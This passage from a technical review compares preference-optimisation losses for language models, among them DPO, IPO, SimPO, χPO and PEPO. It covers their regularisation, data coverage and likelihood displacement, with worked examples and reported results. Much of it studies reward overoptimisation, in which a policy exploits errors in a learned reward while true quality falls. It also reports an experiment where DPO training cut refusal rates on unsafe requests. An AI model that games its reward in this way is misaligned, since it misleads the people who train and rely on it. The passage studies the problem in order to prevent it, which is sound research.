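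The left-hand tail of the loss determines how strongly training pushes the policy to correct pairs it misranks, some of which are mislabelled. *Mind the Gap* (2026) groups DPO with the hinge loss, whose tails are linear, and IPO with the squared hinge, whose tails are quadratic. As a pair becomes more badly misranked, its gradient levels off under a linear tail but keeps growing under a quadratic one. So although IPO restrains the policy on pairs it already ranks correctly, it pushes hard to correct those it misranks. The exponential loss pushes harder still. In a toy experiment, *DPO Unchained* (2025) modifies the left-hand tail of the exponential loss to keep its slope bounded. The modified loss is no longer convex, and the paper draws no firm conclusion from the experiment.

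### Label smoothing and offsets

DPO can acquire a finite target without changing to a squared loss. Label smoothing treats each label as if it had a probability ε of being wrong:

(1 − ε) × (−log σ(z)) + ε × (−log σ(−z))

Chowdhury and colleagues trace this version, conservative DPO, to a 2023 proposal by Mitchell. They show that smoothing subtracts ε from the weight σ(−z) that DPO gives to a pair. Training therefore stops increasing z when σ(−z) = ε, at z = log((1 − ε)/ε), and decreases it beyond that point. This target z is 4.6 for 1% smoothing and 2.2 for 10%. The target margin is z divided by β, so with smoothing, a tenfold increase in β shrinks the target margin tenfold even for a unanimous pair.

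Smoothing also shrinks well-measured preferences. If a fraction p of people prefer A, the policy's implied preference settles at p + ε − 2pε. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) proves a more general form of this result. With 10% smoothing, an 80% preference becomes 74%, and its z falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Heavy smoothing brings DPO close to the original IPO. At 38% smoothing, a unanimous pair has a z of 0.5, the same as in IPO, and an 80% preference has a z of 0.296, compared with 0.3 in IPO.

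Huang and colleagues prefer to vary ε, raising it where the policy's predictions are often wrong. At their theoretical equilibrium, an 80% preference becomes 68%. But a unanimous preference gets no smoothing, so its target is infinite again.

Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO, is by contrast a worse regulariser than plain DPO. It assumes that annotators flip labels at a known rate ε and corrects the loss so that, averaged over the flips, it equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight on each pair. The weight therefore never falls to zero, and on a pair with a single label the margin grows linearly with training time instead of logarithmically.

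Robust DPO nevertheless did best in their experiment on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and they flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, a GPT-2 model trained with robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 for smoothed DPO and 0.82 for IPO. This is probably because the model uses the same parameters for all reviews, so random flips partly cancel across pairs and leave a weakened version of the true preference. Losses that weaken it further then move the policy too little. The ranking may also partly reflect how far each loss moves the policy at a given β.

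An offset shifts the loss curve sideways. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use

−log σ(β × (difference in average log-probability per token) − γ)

with no reference policy, where the difference is the preferred response's average minus the rejected one's. The constant γ keeps the push strong until the preferred response leads by roughly γ. It creates no finite target, since with unanimous labels the loss still falls for ever. It does move a target that smoothing has created: with 10% smoothing, adding γ = 1 to the logistic loss raises the target z from 2.2 to 3.1. Meng and colleagues found that the quality of the model's answers first rose with γ and then fell.

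SimPO's β is not comparable with DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2 to 2.5, but SimPO divides the log-probability of a response by its length, so for a 100-token response the coefficient on the total log-probability is only 0.02 to 0.025. SimPO's β also doesn't hold the policy near a reference model, because the loss doesn't contain one. Meng and colleagues attribute the low KL divergence they measured to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models.

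Yang and colleagues describe DPO as a smoothed hinge loss whose corner lies where the policy's log-odds for a pair equal the reference model's. A larger β makes the corner sharper. The reference model in effect supplies a separate offset for every pair, and SimPO replaces these offsets with one constant. This fits Meng and colleagues' observation that, after DPO, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

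Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, vary the offset from pair to pair and argue that this is equivalent to adaptive label smoothing. Their proof shows that the two losses have equal values, but not that they have equal gradients. A larger offset strengthens the gradient on a pair while smoothing weakens it, so the two losses can have the same value and still move the policy in opposite directions.

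### Whose responses the penalty covers

The squared-margin penalty in the Taylor expansion averages over responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence in RLHF averages over responses that the policy itself produces. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the average squared margin is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence if both responses in each pair come from the current policy and the samples are held fixed during differentiation. The factor is 4, although their formula implies 2 because the derivation drops a factor of 2.

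The squared penalty can be zero even when the policy's KL divergence from the reference is large. Suppose the reference gives responses A and B a probability of 0.495 each and C 0.01, and the dataset compares only A with B. A policy that gives A and B 0.05 each and C 0.9 has a margin of zero between A and B, so its squared penalty is zero, but its KL divergence from the reference is 3.8.

Tang and colleagues' own counterexample uses continuous responses. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the dataset distribution is a mixture of three narrower curves with randomly chosen centres. The policy is the reference shifted by c, the only trainable parameter. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty also has other local minima, some far from c = 0, where gradient descent could get stuck without reducing the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues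 found such a case within five random draws.

The false minima depend on the policy being able to move in only one way. In a tabular setting, the squared penalty is convex in the scores, so it has no false minima. Training also starts at the reference, where both penalties are at their lowest. The example is therefore more useful as an objection to arguments from global minima than as a prediction of what DPO will do.

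Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the squared penalty while training language models on a summarisation task. The two moved together when β was large, but less closely when β was small and the policy had moved far from the reference policy. Where they moved together, the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30 and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Both rose about a hundredfold, as they would if they were simply proportional. Tang and colleagues instead take these figures as a sign that KL is difficult to control through the dataset, since small changes in the penalty accompany large changes in KL.

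### Six losses on one summarisation task

To compare the losses, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge summaries and relabelled the dataset with its preferences. They trained much smaller policies for 20,000 steps with each loss, using a wide range of β values and two learning rates. The same judge compared each checkpoint with a fixed opponent, a policy trained against that judge.

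For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, the usual sign of overoptimisation. The curves nearly coincided, but the losses reached their peaks at different values of β, about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses also kept the model closest to the reference, followed by the hinge loss, while the remaining three let it move furthest. At small β, the losses hardly differed.

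Tang and colleagues say that theory predicts this, but the Taylor expansion explains only part of it. The expansion puts a factor of 2 between the best β for the logistic and squared losses, not 10, although the sweep may have been too coarse to tell. A bigger problem is that the exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss, f″(0)/|f′(0)| = 1, but behaved like the logistic loss. The tails of the losses fit the results better, because the exponential and logistic losses both keep increasing the margin on pairs where the squared loss has already reached its minimum.

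A second evaluation used the original human labels, with a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge. Every loss did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, and head-to-head comparisons at β = 0.1 were roughly even. So the best β depends on the labels and the judge as well as on the loss. These 2024 results, from small models on one task, support the view that switching between these losses mostly changes which β gives a given result, at least when the developer can pick the best checkpoint.

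### Does curvature matter?

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, argue that the loss also matters because a flat loss gives little information about the right margin. Policies with very different margins have almost the same loss. The logistic loss has a curvature of σ(z)σ(−z) with respect to z, which is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.0066 at z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere.

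Their theorem takes as its benchmark a policy π* that achieves the ideal margin on every pair. If a trained policy π has an average loss within δ of the benchmark's, then

average KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(δ/c) + √(Cδ/c) + ½ e^R × Cδ/c

Here c is the curvature around the optimum, C measures how poorly the data cover the responses π* would produce, and R bounds the size of the margins. A smaller c makes every term worse.

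The theorem doesn't determine which loss to use, because each loss has its own π*. The squared loss's π* exists only if preference probabilities are linear in reward differences, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues concede is less realistic than the Bradley-Terry model.

One test of this idea used a 770-million-parameter model and a standard dataset of Reddit summaries, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge. Under the logistic loss (DPO), the policy's win rate against its starting point peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, even though the runs included an explicit KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. The squared loss improved about as quickly and held its gains for the rest of the 20,000 steps. At the end, the average margin was 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss. The measured curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss, a ratio of about 3,000.

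This difference in stability is large, but the two losses ran at different regularisation strengths. Agarwal and colleagues tuned β over 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and report DPO at 0.1 and the squared loss at 0.5. In the form of the squared loss they use, taken from Tang and colleagues, β = 0.5 is locally equivalent to DPO at β = 1, ten times the value in their DPO run. In units of z the final gap is 7.3 against 2.3, a much smaller difference than the one in the margins. Agarwal and colleagues' base learning rate was also at least three times Tang and colleagues', which may help explain why one team saw a collapse and the other saw similar peaks.

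The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. With R at 73.2, the factor e^R is about 10^32, so the bound places no useful limit on the DPO policy. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of low curvature from that of large margins, since for the logistic loss one implies the other. Label smoothing would be a useful comparison because it leaves the curvature at any given z unchanged but stops z from growing without limit. With 10% smoothing, the curvature at the target is 0.09, more than a hundred times what Agarwal and colleagues measured for DPO.

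## Why does a KL penalty fail where the data are thin?

A learned reward is reliable only for responses similar to those that people have compared. Training favours the responses with the highest learned reward, and some of these score highly only because their reward was estimated from few comparisons. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

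This differs from ordinary overfitting. A reward model can accurately predict new comparisons from the same source and still be badly wrong about the trained policy's responses, because training changes which responses the policy produces.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that a policy would produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that the reference policy generated the dataset, and measure coverage with the coefficient

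C(π) = E[π(y)/πref(y)], with y drawn from π

A larger coefficient means worse coverage. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, and a policy that always gives the same response y has a coefficient of 1/πref(y).

Suppose the reference gives some response a probability of 0.0001. Moving all the probability to that response costs log 10,000 = 9.2 in KL divergence, but its coverage coefficient is 10,000. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, is the coefficient minus 1, or 9,999. (Huang and colleagues halve it, which gives about 5,000.)

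A response with a probability of 0.0001 appears about once in a dataset of 10,000 responses, and 37% of such datasets don't contain it at all. If it appears once and wins its comparison, its best-fitting reward is infinite, so the estimate is nearly worthless. A response with a probability of 0.01 would appear about 100 times, and the typical error in its reward would be about ten times smaller. Between the two cases, the amount of data on the response rises by a factor of 100 and the coverage coefficient falls by the same factor, but the KL divergence only halves, from 9.2 to 4.6.

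So a KL penalty does too little to discourage moving to rare responses. Suppose the estimated reward is mistakenly 1 for the rare response and 0 for all others. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the rare response by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from about 0.01% to 69%.

Theorists compare methods by how much data they need to do nearly as well as some comparator policy. Under a single-policy guarantee, this amount depends only on how well the data cover the comparator, while under an all-policy guarantee it depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Suppose the coverage coefficient C is 2 for the comparator and 10,000 for the worst-covered policy. Ignoring constants, coming within 0.1 of the comparator's average reward takes about C/0.1² comparisons, which is 200 under the single-policy guarantee and a million under the all-policy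 one. A single-policy guarantee also limits how far training can lower average reward below the reference policy's, because the reference can serve as the comparator, with a coefficient of 1.

DPO has only an all-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues conclude that this is because existing methods use the data poorly, not because the data lack information, and that a stronger penalty can achieve a single-policy guarantee from the same comparisons.

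### χ² preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues' method, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), starts from an objective with two penalties:

maximise over π: E[r(y)] − β χ²(π ‖ πref) − β KL(π ‖ πref)

As with DPO, solving for the reward turns this into a loss on pairs. The optimal policy satisfies

r(y) = β φ(π(y)/πref(y)) + constant, where φ(z) = z + log z

DPO uses φ(z) = log z. χPO replaces this with the new φ in the DPO loss, which takes about one line of code. It also clips the difference in implied reward between two responses to at most twice the largest possible reward.

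The KL penalty remains because, with the χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and their rewards can't then be recovered from the policy. Any positive amount of KL penalty prevents this, and the guarantee is the same however small the amount.

Close to the reference, χPO at β behaves like DPO at 2β, because both terms of φ grow at the same rate there. Further away, the extra z dominates. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty lets the policy multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β), while χPO allows only about 1 + R/β. In the earlier example, where a rare response has a mistaken reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the policy produces that response 0.09% of the time under χPO, compared with 69% under the KL penalty.

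With a suitable β, the learned policy's average reward falls short of that of a comparator π* by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C(π*) log(N/δ)/n)

where n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies the model could represent, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and V limits the differences in implied reward. Only the comparator's coverage appears.

The result depends on strong assumptions: preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, both responses in each pair come from the reference, and the model can represent the optimum of the new objective. Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no method can achieve a comparable single-policy guarantee. The factor e^(2R) is also large, at about 22,000 when R = 5. The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, which a developer would not normally know.

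### Why the χ² penalty works

Let ε² be the mean squared error of the learned reward differences on responses from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on responses from any other policy π is at most ε√C(π). Coverage therefore determines how far accuracy on the dataset carries over to a new policy.

The χPO policy maximises the penalised objective for its own implied reward. Leaving out constants, the learned reward for this policy can be too high by ε√C, but the penalty subtracts about βC/2. The difference is at most ε²/(2β), however poor the coverage. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because the KL divergence of a policy that always gives one response is log C, and ε√C − β log C grows without bound as C increases.

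The χ² penalty also lowers the comparator's objective value by about βC(π*). The best β balances this reduction against the protection from overrating.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four responses. The reference produces A half the time, B and C with probability 1/(2n) each, and D the rest of the time. The model can represent only two reward functions, both of which give A a reward of ½ and D a reward of 0. The first, which is correct, gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the second swaps these two rewards.

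With n = 1,000 comparisons, about 14% of datasets contain neither B nor C. The two reward functions then fit equally well, and training may learn the wrong one. The table shows the results in that case. Always answering A would earn 0.5.

| β | DPO: probability of C | DPO: true reward | χPO: probability of C | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
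| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.37 | 0.001 | 0.31 |

χPO still does well when β is small, whereas DPO collapses. But DPO does nearly as well as χPO if each uses its best β, so this example alone doesn't show that DPO must fail. For that, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which A is only slightly better than the other responses. A β large enough to avoid C on the first prompt is then too large to exploit the small difference on the second. DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, so halving it can mean squaring the number of comparisons. χPO's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many.

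### Adding a supervised term to DPO

Another proposal adds to the DPO loss a supervised term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to responses from the reference. The justification is that the policy should do as well as possible under the least favourable reward function that fits the data. In the four-response example, such a policy would mostly answer A, because either B or C could be worthless.

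However, the derivation reverses the order, first finding the least favourable reward function and then the best policy for it. The two orders give the same answer if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. A set of two functions is not convex, and the set of functions that a neural network can represent is generally not convex either.

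With the order reversed, training can produce either a policy that favours B or one that favours C. Both have the same DPO loss, because neither B nor C is in the data, and the same supervised term, because the reference gives B and C equal probability. So nothing prevents training from producing the policy that favours C. In a tabular setting where rewards can take any value in a range, the set of possible rewards is convex and this objection doesn't apply.

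### Results on summarisation

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, averaged over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
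| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when training is long or β is small, as in the four-response example. It also stayed much closer to the reference at the same β, so part of its advantage comes from stronger regularisation. These results show that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β better than DPO, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

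### When the reference did not generate the data

χPO treats a response as uncertain if the reference rarely produces it. This makes sense only if the reference generated the dataset, and often it didn't. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, test this problem with three responses whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The dataset draws these responses with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03, so it covers the best one well and the other two poorly.

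In one test, where the reference has the same probabilities as the dataset, χPO beats DPO, which sometimes overestimates one of the poorly covered responses. In another, the reference gives the first two responses a probability of 0.00025 each and the third 0.9995. Both methods fail this test, DPO for the same reason as before. The policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of 4,000 against the reference, but only 1.08 against the actual data. χPO therefore treats the response with the most data as poorly covered and the one with the least data as well covered.

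More data would not fix this at the β they used, 0.001. Even if the reward gap were known to be exactly 0.5, χPO's optimal policy would give the best response only about 12% of the time. Lowering β to 0.0001 would raise this to nearly 100%, but would also weaken the protection against errors in the reward.

Barla and colleagues' remedy, PEPO, estimates uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble (a group of models trained for the same task). It has three steps:

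- Split the comparisons into separate subsets.
- Train a policy on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss.
- Score each response by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after an adjustment that puts the policies on a common scale, and rescale the scores to sum to one.

Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Ignoring the scale adjustment, the minimum values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and normalising these to sum to 1 gives 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Policies trained on different subsets tend to agree about responses with plenty of data and disagree about the rest. Taking the minimum therefore implements pessimism, the principle of judging an uncertain option by a low estimate of its value. This requires no knowledge of how the dataset was produced. In the test where χPO failed, PEPO found the best response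 once it had enough data.

PEPO's single-policy guarantee holds only in the tabular setting, and the data it requires grow with the square of the number of possible responses. This makes the guarantee useless for a language model with 10^470 possible responses. The theorem also requires an ensemble of 19 policies even for one prompt, three responses and a 5% chance of failure, while the language-model experiments used two or three.

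Those experiments trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test of instruction-following. At each method's best point in training, PEPO scored 76.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised term. On Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Plain DPO improved for a few passes over the data and then declined. Stopping DPO when its loss on held-out comparisons was lowest did not select the best model, so early stopping is not a fully dependable safeguard.

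Whether pessimism explains PEPO's results is less clear. In these experiments, Barla and colleagues took the minimum for each token rather than for each whole response, a faster approximation that the theorem doesn't cover. They also tried scoring responses by the ensemble's average probability minus a multiple of its standard deviation. A multiple of 0.1 worked better than the larger value their theory requires. Subtracting so little leaves the score close to a plain average, so some of PEPO's gain may come from combining several models.

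### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can also fail because a few responses have very large errors in their rewards. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0 as t grows.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy could raise the chance of an error above one million from 10^(−18) to 10^(−5) and keep all other responses in their original proportions. The average learned reward rises by at least 10, because 10^(−5) × 10^6 = 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Average true quality hardly changes, since 99,999 responses in 100,000 come from the same distribution as before.

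A threshold of one billion would give the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0000004. But if errors fall off like e^(−t), the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10, however high the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in general, if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy achieves that reward at that divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than its average under the reference.

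The exact solution given earlier also fails in this situation, because the normalising sum Z is infinite at every β. No β is therefore large enough to give the penalised objective a maximum. A χ² penalty would work better. In the example with a threshold of one million, the χ² divergence is about 100 million.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case true quality could improve. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, which they expect to leave true quality close to the reference policy's.

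They also prove a positive result. If error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. Independence is essential. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and errors occur only on responses whose quality is between −1 and 1, where they are normal with a larger spread. Selecting for ever higher learned reward then brings average quality to at most 1, because the very highest scores come from errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

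The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two models and 16,000 ordinary chatbot responses with one of them, and most of the distributions were close to normal. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

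Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain the overoptimisation that researchers already observe. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect a dependence between error and quality. Thin data could create this dependence if the responses missing from the dataset also tend to be bad. Bounding the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure but not the failure from thin data, which occurred in the four-response example even though every reward was between 0 and 1.

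### Fresh samples from the policy

A DPO policy can fit its dataset and still move far from its reference on other responses. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a DPO policy can match the true rewards almost perfectly on the responses that the reference covers and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. In the paper's example, there are three responses, one of which the reference never produces. The policy slightly lowers the probabilities of the other two and gives the freed probability to that one. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL divergence would be finite, though possibly very large.

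Two-stage RLHF avoids this because its penalty applies to the policy's own responses. If the learned reward is always between −R and R, the optimal policy can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference. The penalty can't exceed this gain, or the policy would do worse than the reference on the objective. So the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. Song and colleagues conclude that RLHF needs good coverage only of policies within this distance of the reference, while DPO needs it for all policies.

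This is an advantage, but it doesn't remove Huang and colleagues' objection. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 0.0001 has a KL divergence of only 9.2, so the limit allows policies that the data cover very poorly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios.

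Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds an explicit KL penalty to DPO. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on labelled pairs from the dataset and estimates the KL divergence on new responses sampled from the current policy. Because the new responses don't have to be labelled, HyPO doesn't need a reward model.

On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered its KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0. HyPO still had a lower win rate than full reinforcement learning with a reward model. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

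Unlabelled samples can help restrain a policy, but they provide no information about whether an unfamiliar response is good. Labelling fresh samples can provide that information. The KL-penalised policy that wrongly favoured a rare response produced it 69% of the time, so 100 new responses would include it about 69 times, compared with about once in the original 10,000. Labelling a few of these new responses would reveal the mistake, though collecting new labels during training is expensive.

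## What changes when responses share the same parameters?

In a tabular setting, where each response has its own score, a training step on one pair raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's, and leaves all other scores unchanged. The preferred response therefore always becomes more likely. In a language model, the same step changes parameters that all responses depend on, including responses that nobody compared.

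The DPO loss does not limit this, because it depends only on the margin. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that the probabilities of both responses can fall towards zero while the loss remains at its minimum, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that training can reduce the loss by lowering only the rejected response's probability. At the single-label optimum that Fisch and colleagues describe, preferred responses need only a probability above zero, and the remaining probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

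### A preferred response that becomes less likely

Suppose A is a concise answer, B is a longer one and C is a single word. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The trained model has one trainable parameter, θ, which controls brevity. The model adds θ to A's score, 3θ to C's and nothing to B's. In the only comparison in the data, A is preferred to B. The margin then equals θ, so DPO increases θ.

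| θ (margin) | A | B | C | A, if each response had its own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The single-word answer becomes the usual one, although it appears in no comparison. In this model, A becomes more likely only while it is shorter than the policy's average answer, which holds until about θ = 1. By θ = 2, both A and B are less likely than under the reference.

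β limits how far the policy moves but not where the probability goes. If people prefer A 73% of the time, the DPO margin settles at 1/β, so training ends at θ = 1 when β = 1 and at θ = 3 when β = 1/3. With a unanimous label, the probability of C approaches 1 at every β. IPO would stop at a finite θ, but it moves in the same direction.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the loss decreases. The paper calls this benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

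Their simplest experiments train a model on one prompt, which asks whether it agrees with a statement, and one pair of single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. (These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.) Some of the displacement was benign. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes". IPO gave similar results.

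The mechanism resembles the brevity example. A language model turns the prompt into a hidden embedding, the vector h. Each token has a vector W, and the token's score is the inner product of W and h. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves h in the direction W(No) − W(Never), which raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way. The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with disagreeing, and moving h along it can raise the score of "Yes" more than the score of "No".

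Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token can't become less likely if h is fixed and only the tokens' own vectors change. This rules out an earlier explanation of displacement that assumed a fixed h, and it means that displacement requires something the responses share.

For longer responses, they propose the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let a be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the preferred response, and b the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

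CHES = a·b − a·a

A high CHES score means that the rejected response's embeddings point the same way as the preferred one's and have at least as large a sum. To test whether the score predicts displacement, Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the CHES ranking. The probability of preferred responses fell further in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. Almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score higher, and the score therefore partly measures length.

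The most worrying experiment trained models only to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a refusal counted as better than a non-refusal. The models already refused most of the time, so for over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model chose the preferred one. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out requests.

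Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tend to have low scores, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by discarding pairs in which both responses are refusals or both are non-refusals. Either way, comparing two refusals doesn't seem to train the model to keep refusing.

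### When a falling likelihood matters

DPO has improved many models despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is usually harmful. Any particular 300-token answer already has a negligible probability, so a further fall may hardly change what users see. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found that a few tokens account for much of the change. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but in each response the worst-affected token's typically fell by about 10. A fall of that size in one token can make the whole response thousands of times less likely.

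*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO worsened performance on mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses are correct on these tasks. If training makes a correct solution less probable, the lost probability is therefore likely to go to a wrong one.

Whether a fall counts as displacement also depends on the starting point it is measured from. *ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that handle images and text. Under DPO, the preferred response's implied reward (β times its log-ratio to the reference) rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. But an implied reward above zero means that the response is still more likely than under the reference, so by Razin and colleagues' definition no displacement had occurred by then.

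### A penalty on the dataset's responses only

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that DPO's loss can be derived from either of two penalties. One is the usual KL divergence. The other includes only the responses in the dataset, each contributing πref × t log t, where πref is the response's reference probability and t is its probability divided by πref.

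The function t log t, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The full KL divergence includes every response, so probability taken from one has to go to others that it also includes. Under the restricted penalty, that probability can go to responses outside the dataset without being penalised. If one of those responses has a reward at least as high as any in the dataset, the optimal policy cuts every response in the dataset to 37% of its reference probability or less. This doesn't prove that DPO training will find such a policy, but the loss doesn't discourage it.

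The SquaredPO method replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In effect, it divides β by t, so the regularisation on a response strengthens as its probability falls. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries with each method, using β = 0.01. After one, two and four passes through the data, DPO won 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7% of comparisons with the starting model, while SquaredPO won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%.

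SquaredPO avoided the decline but barely improved on the starting model. It is also a much stronger regulariser than DPO at the same β. If only the rejected response's probability is lowered, bringing the argument of the logistic function to 1 requires dividing that probability by e^100 under DPO, but by about 30 under SquaredPO.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) also attributes the problem to an incomplete regulariser. The complete version gives all unobserved responses the same probability ratio to the reference, which also sets the level of the labelled ones. Computing it exactly would require going through every possible response, so the method approximates it.

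### When the model cannot express the preferences

The failure that Gopalan and colleagues find in models with limited capacity affects DPO's exact optimum, whereas displacement could result only from how training proceeds. With such models, DPO is misspecified in the statistical sense, meaning that it fits a model that cannot represent the process that produced the data.

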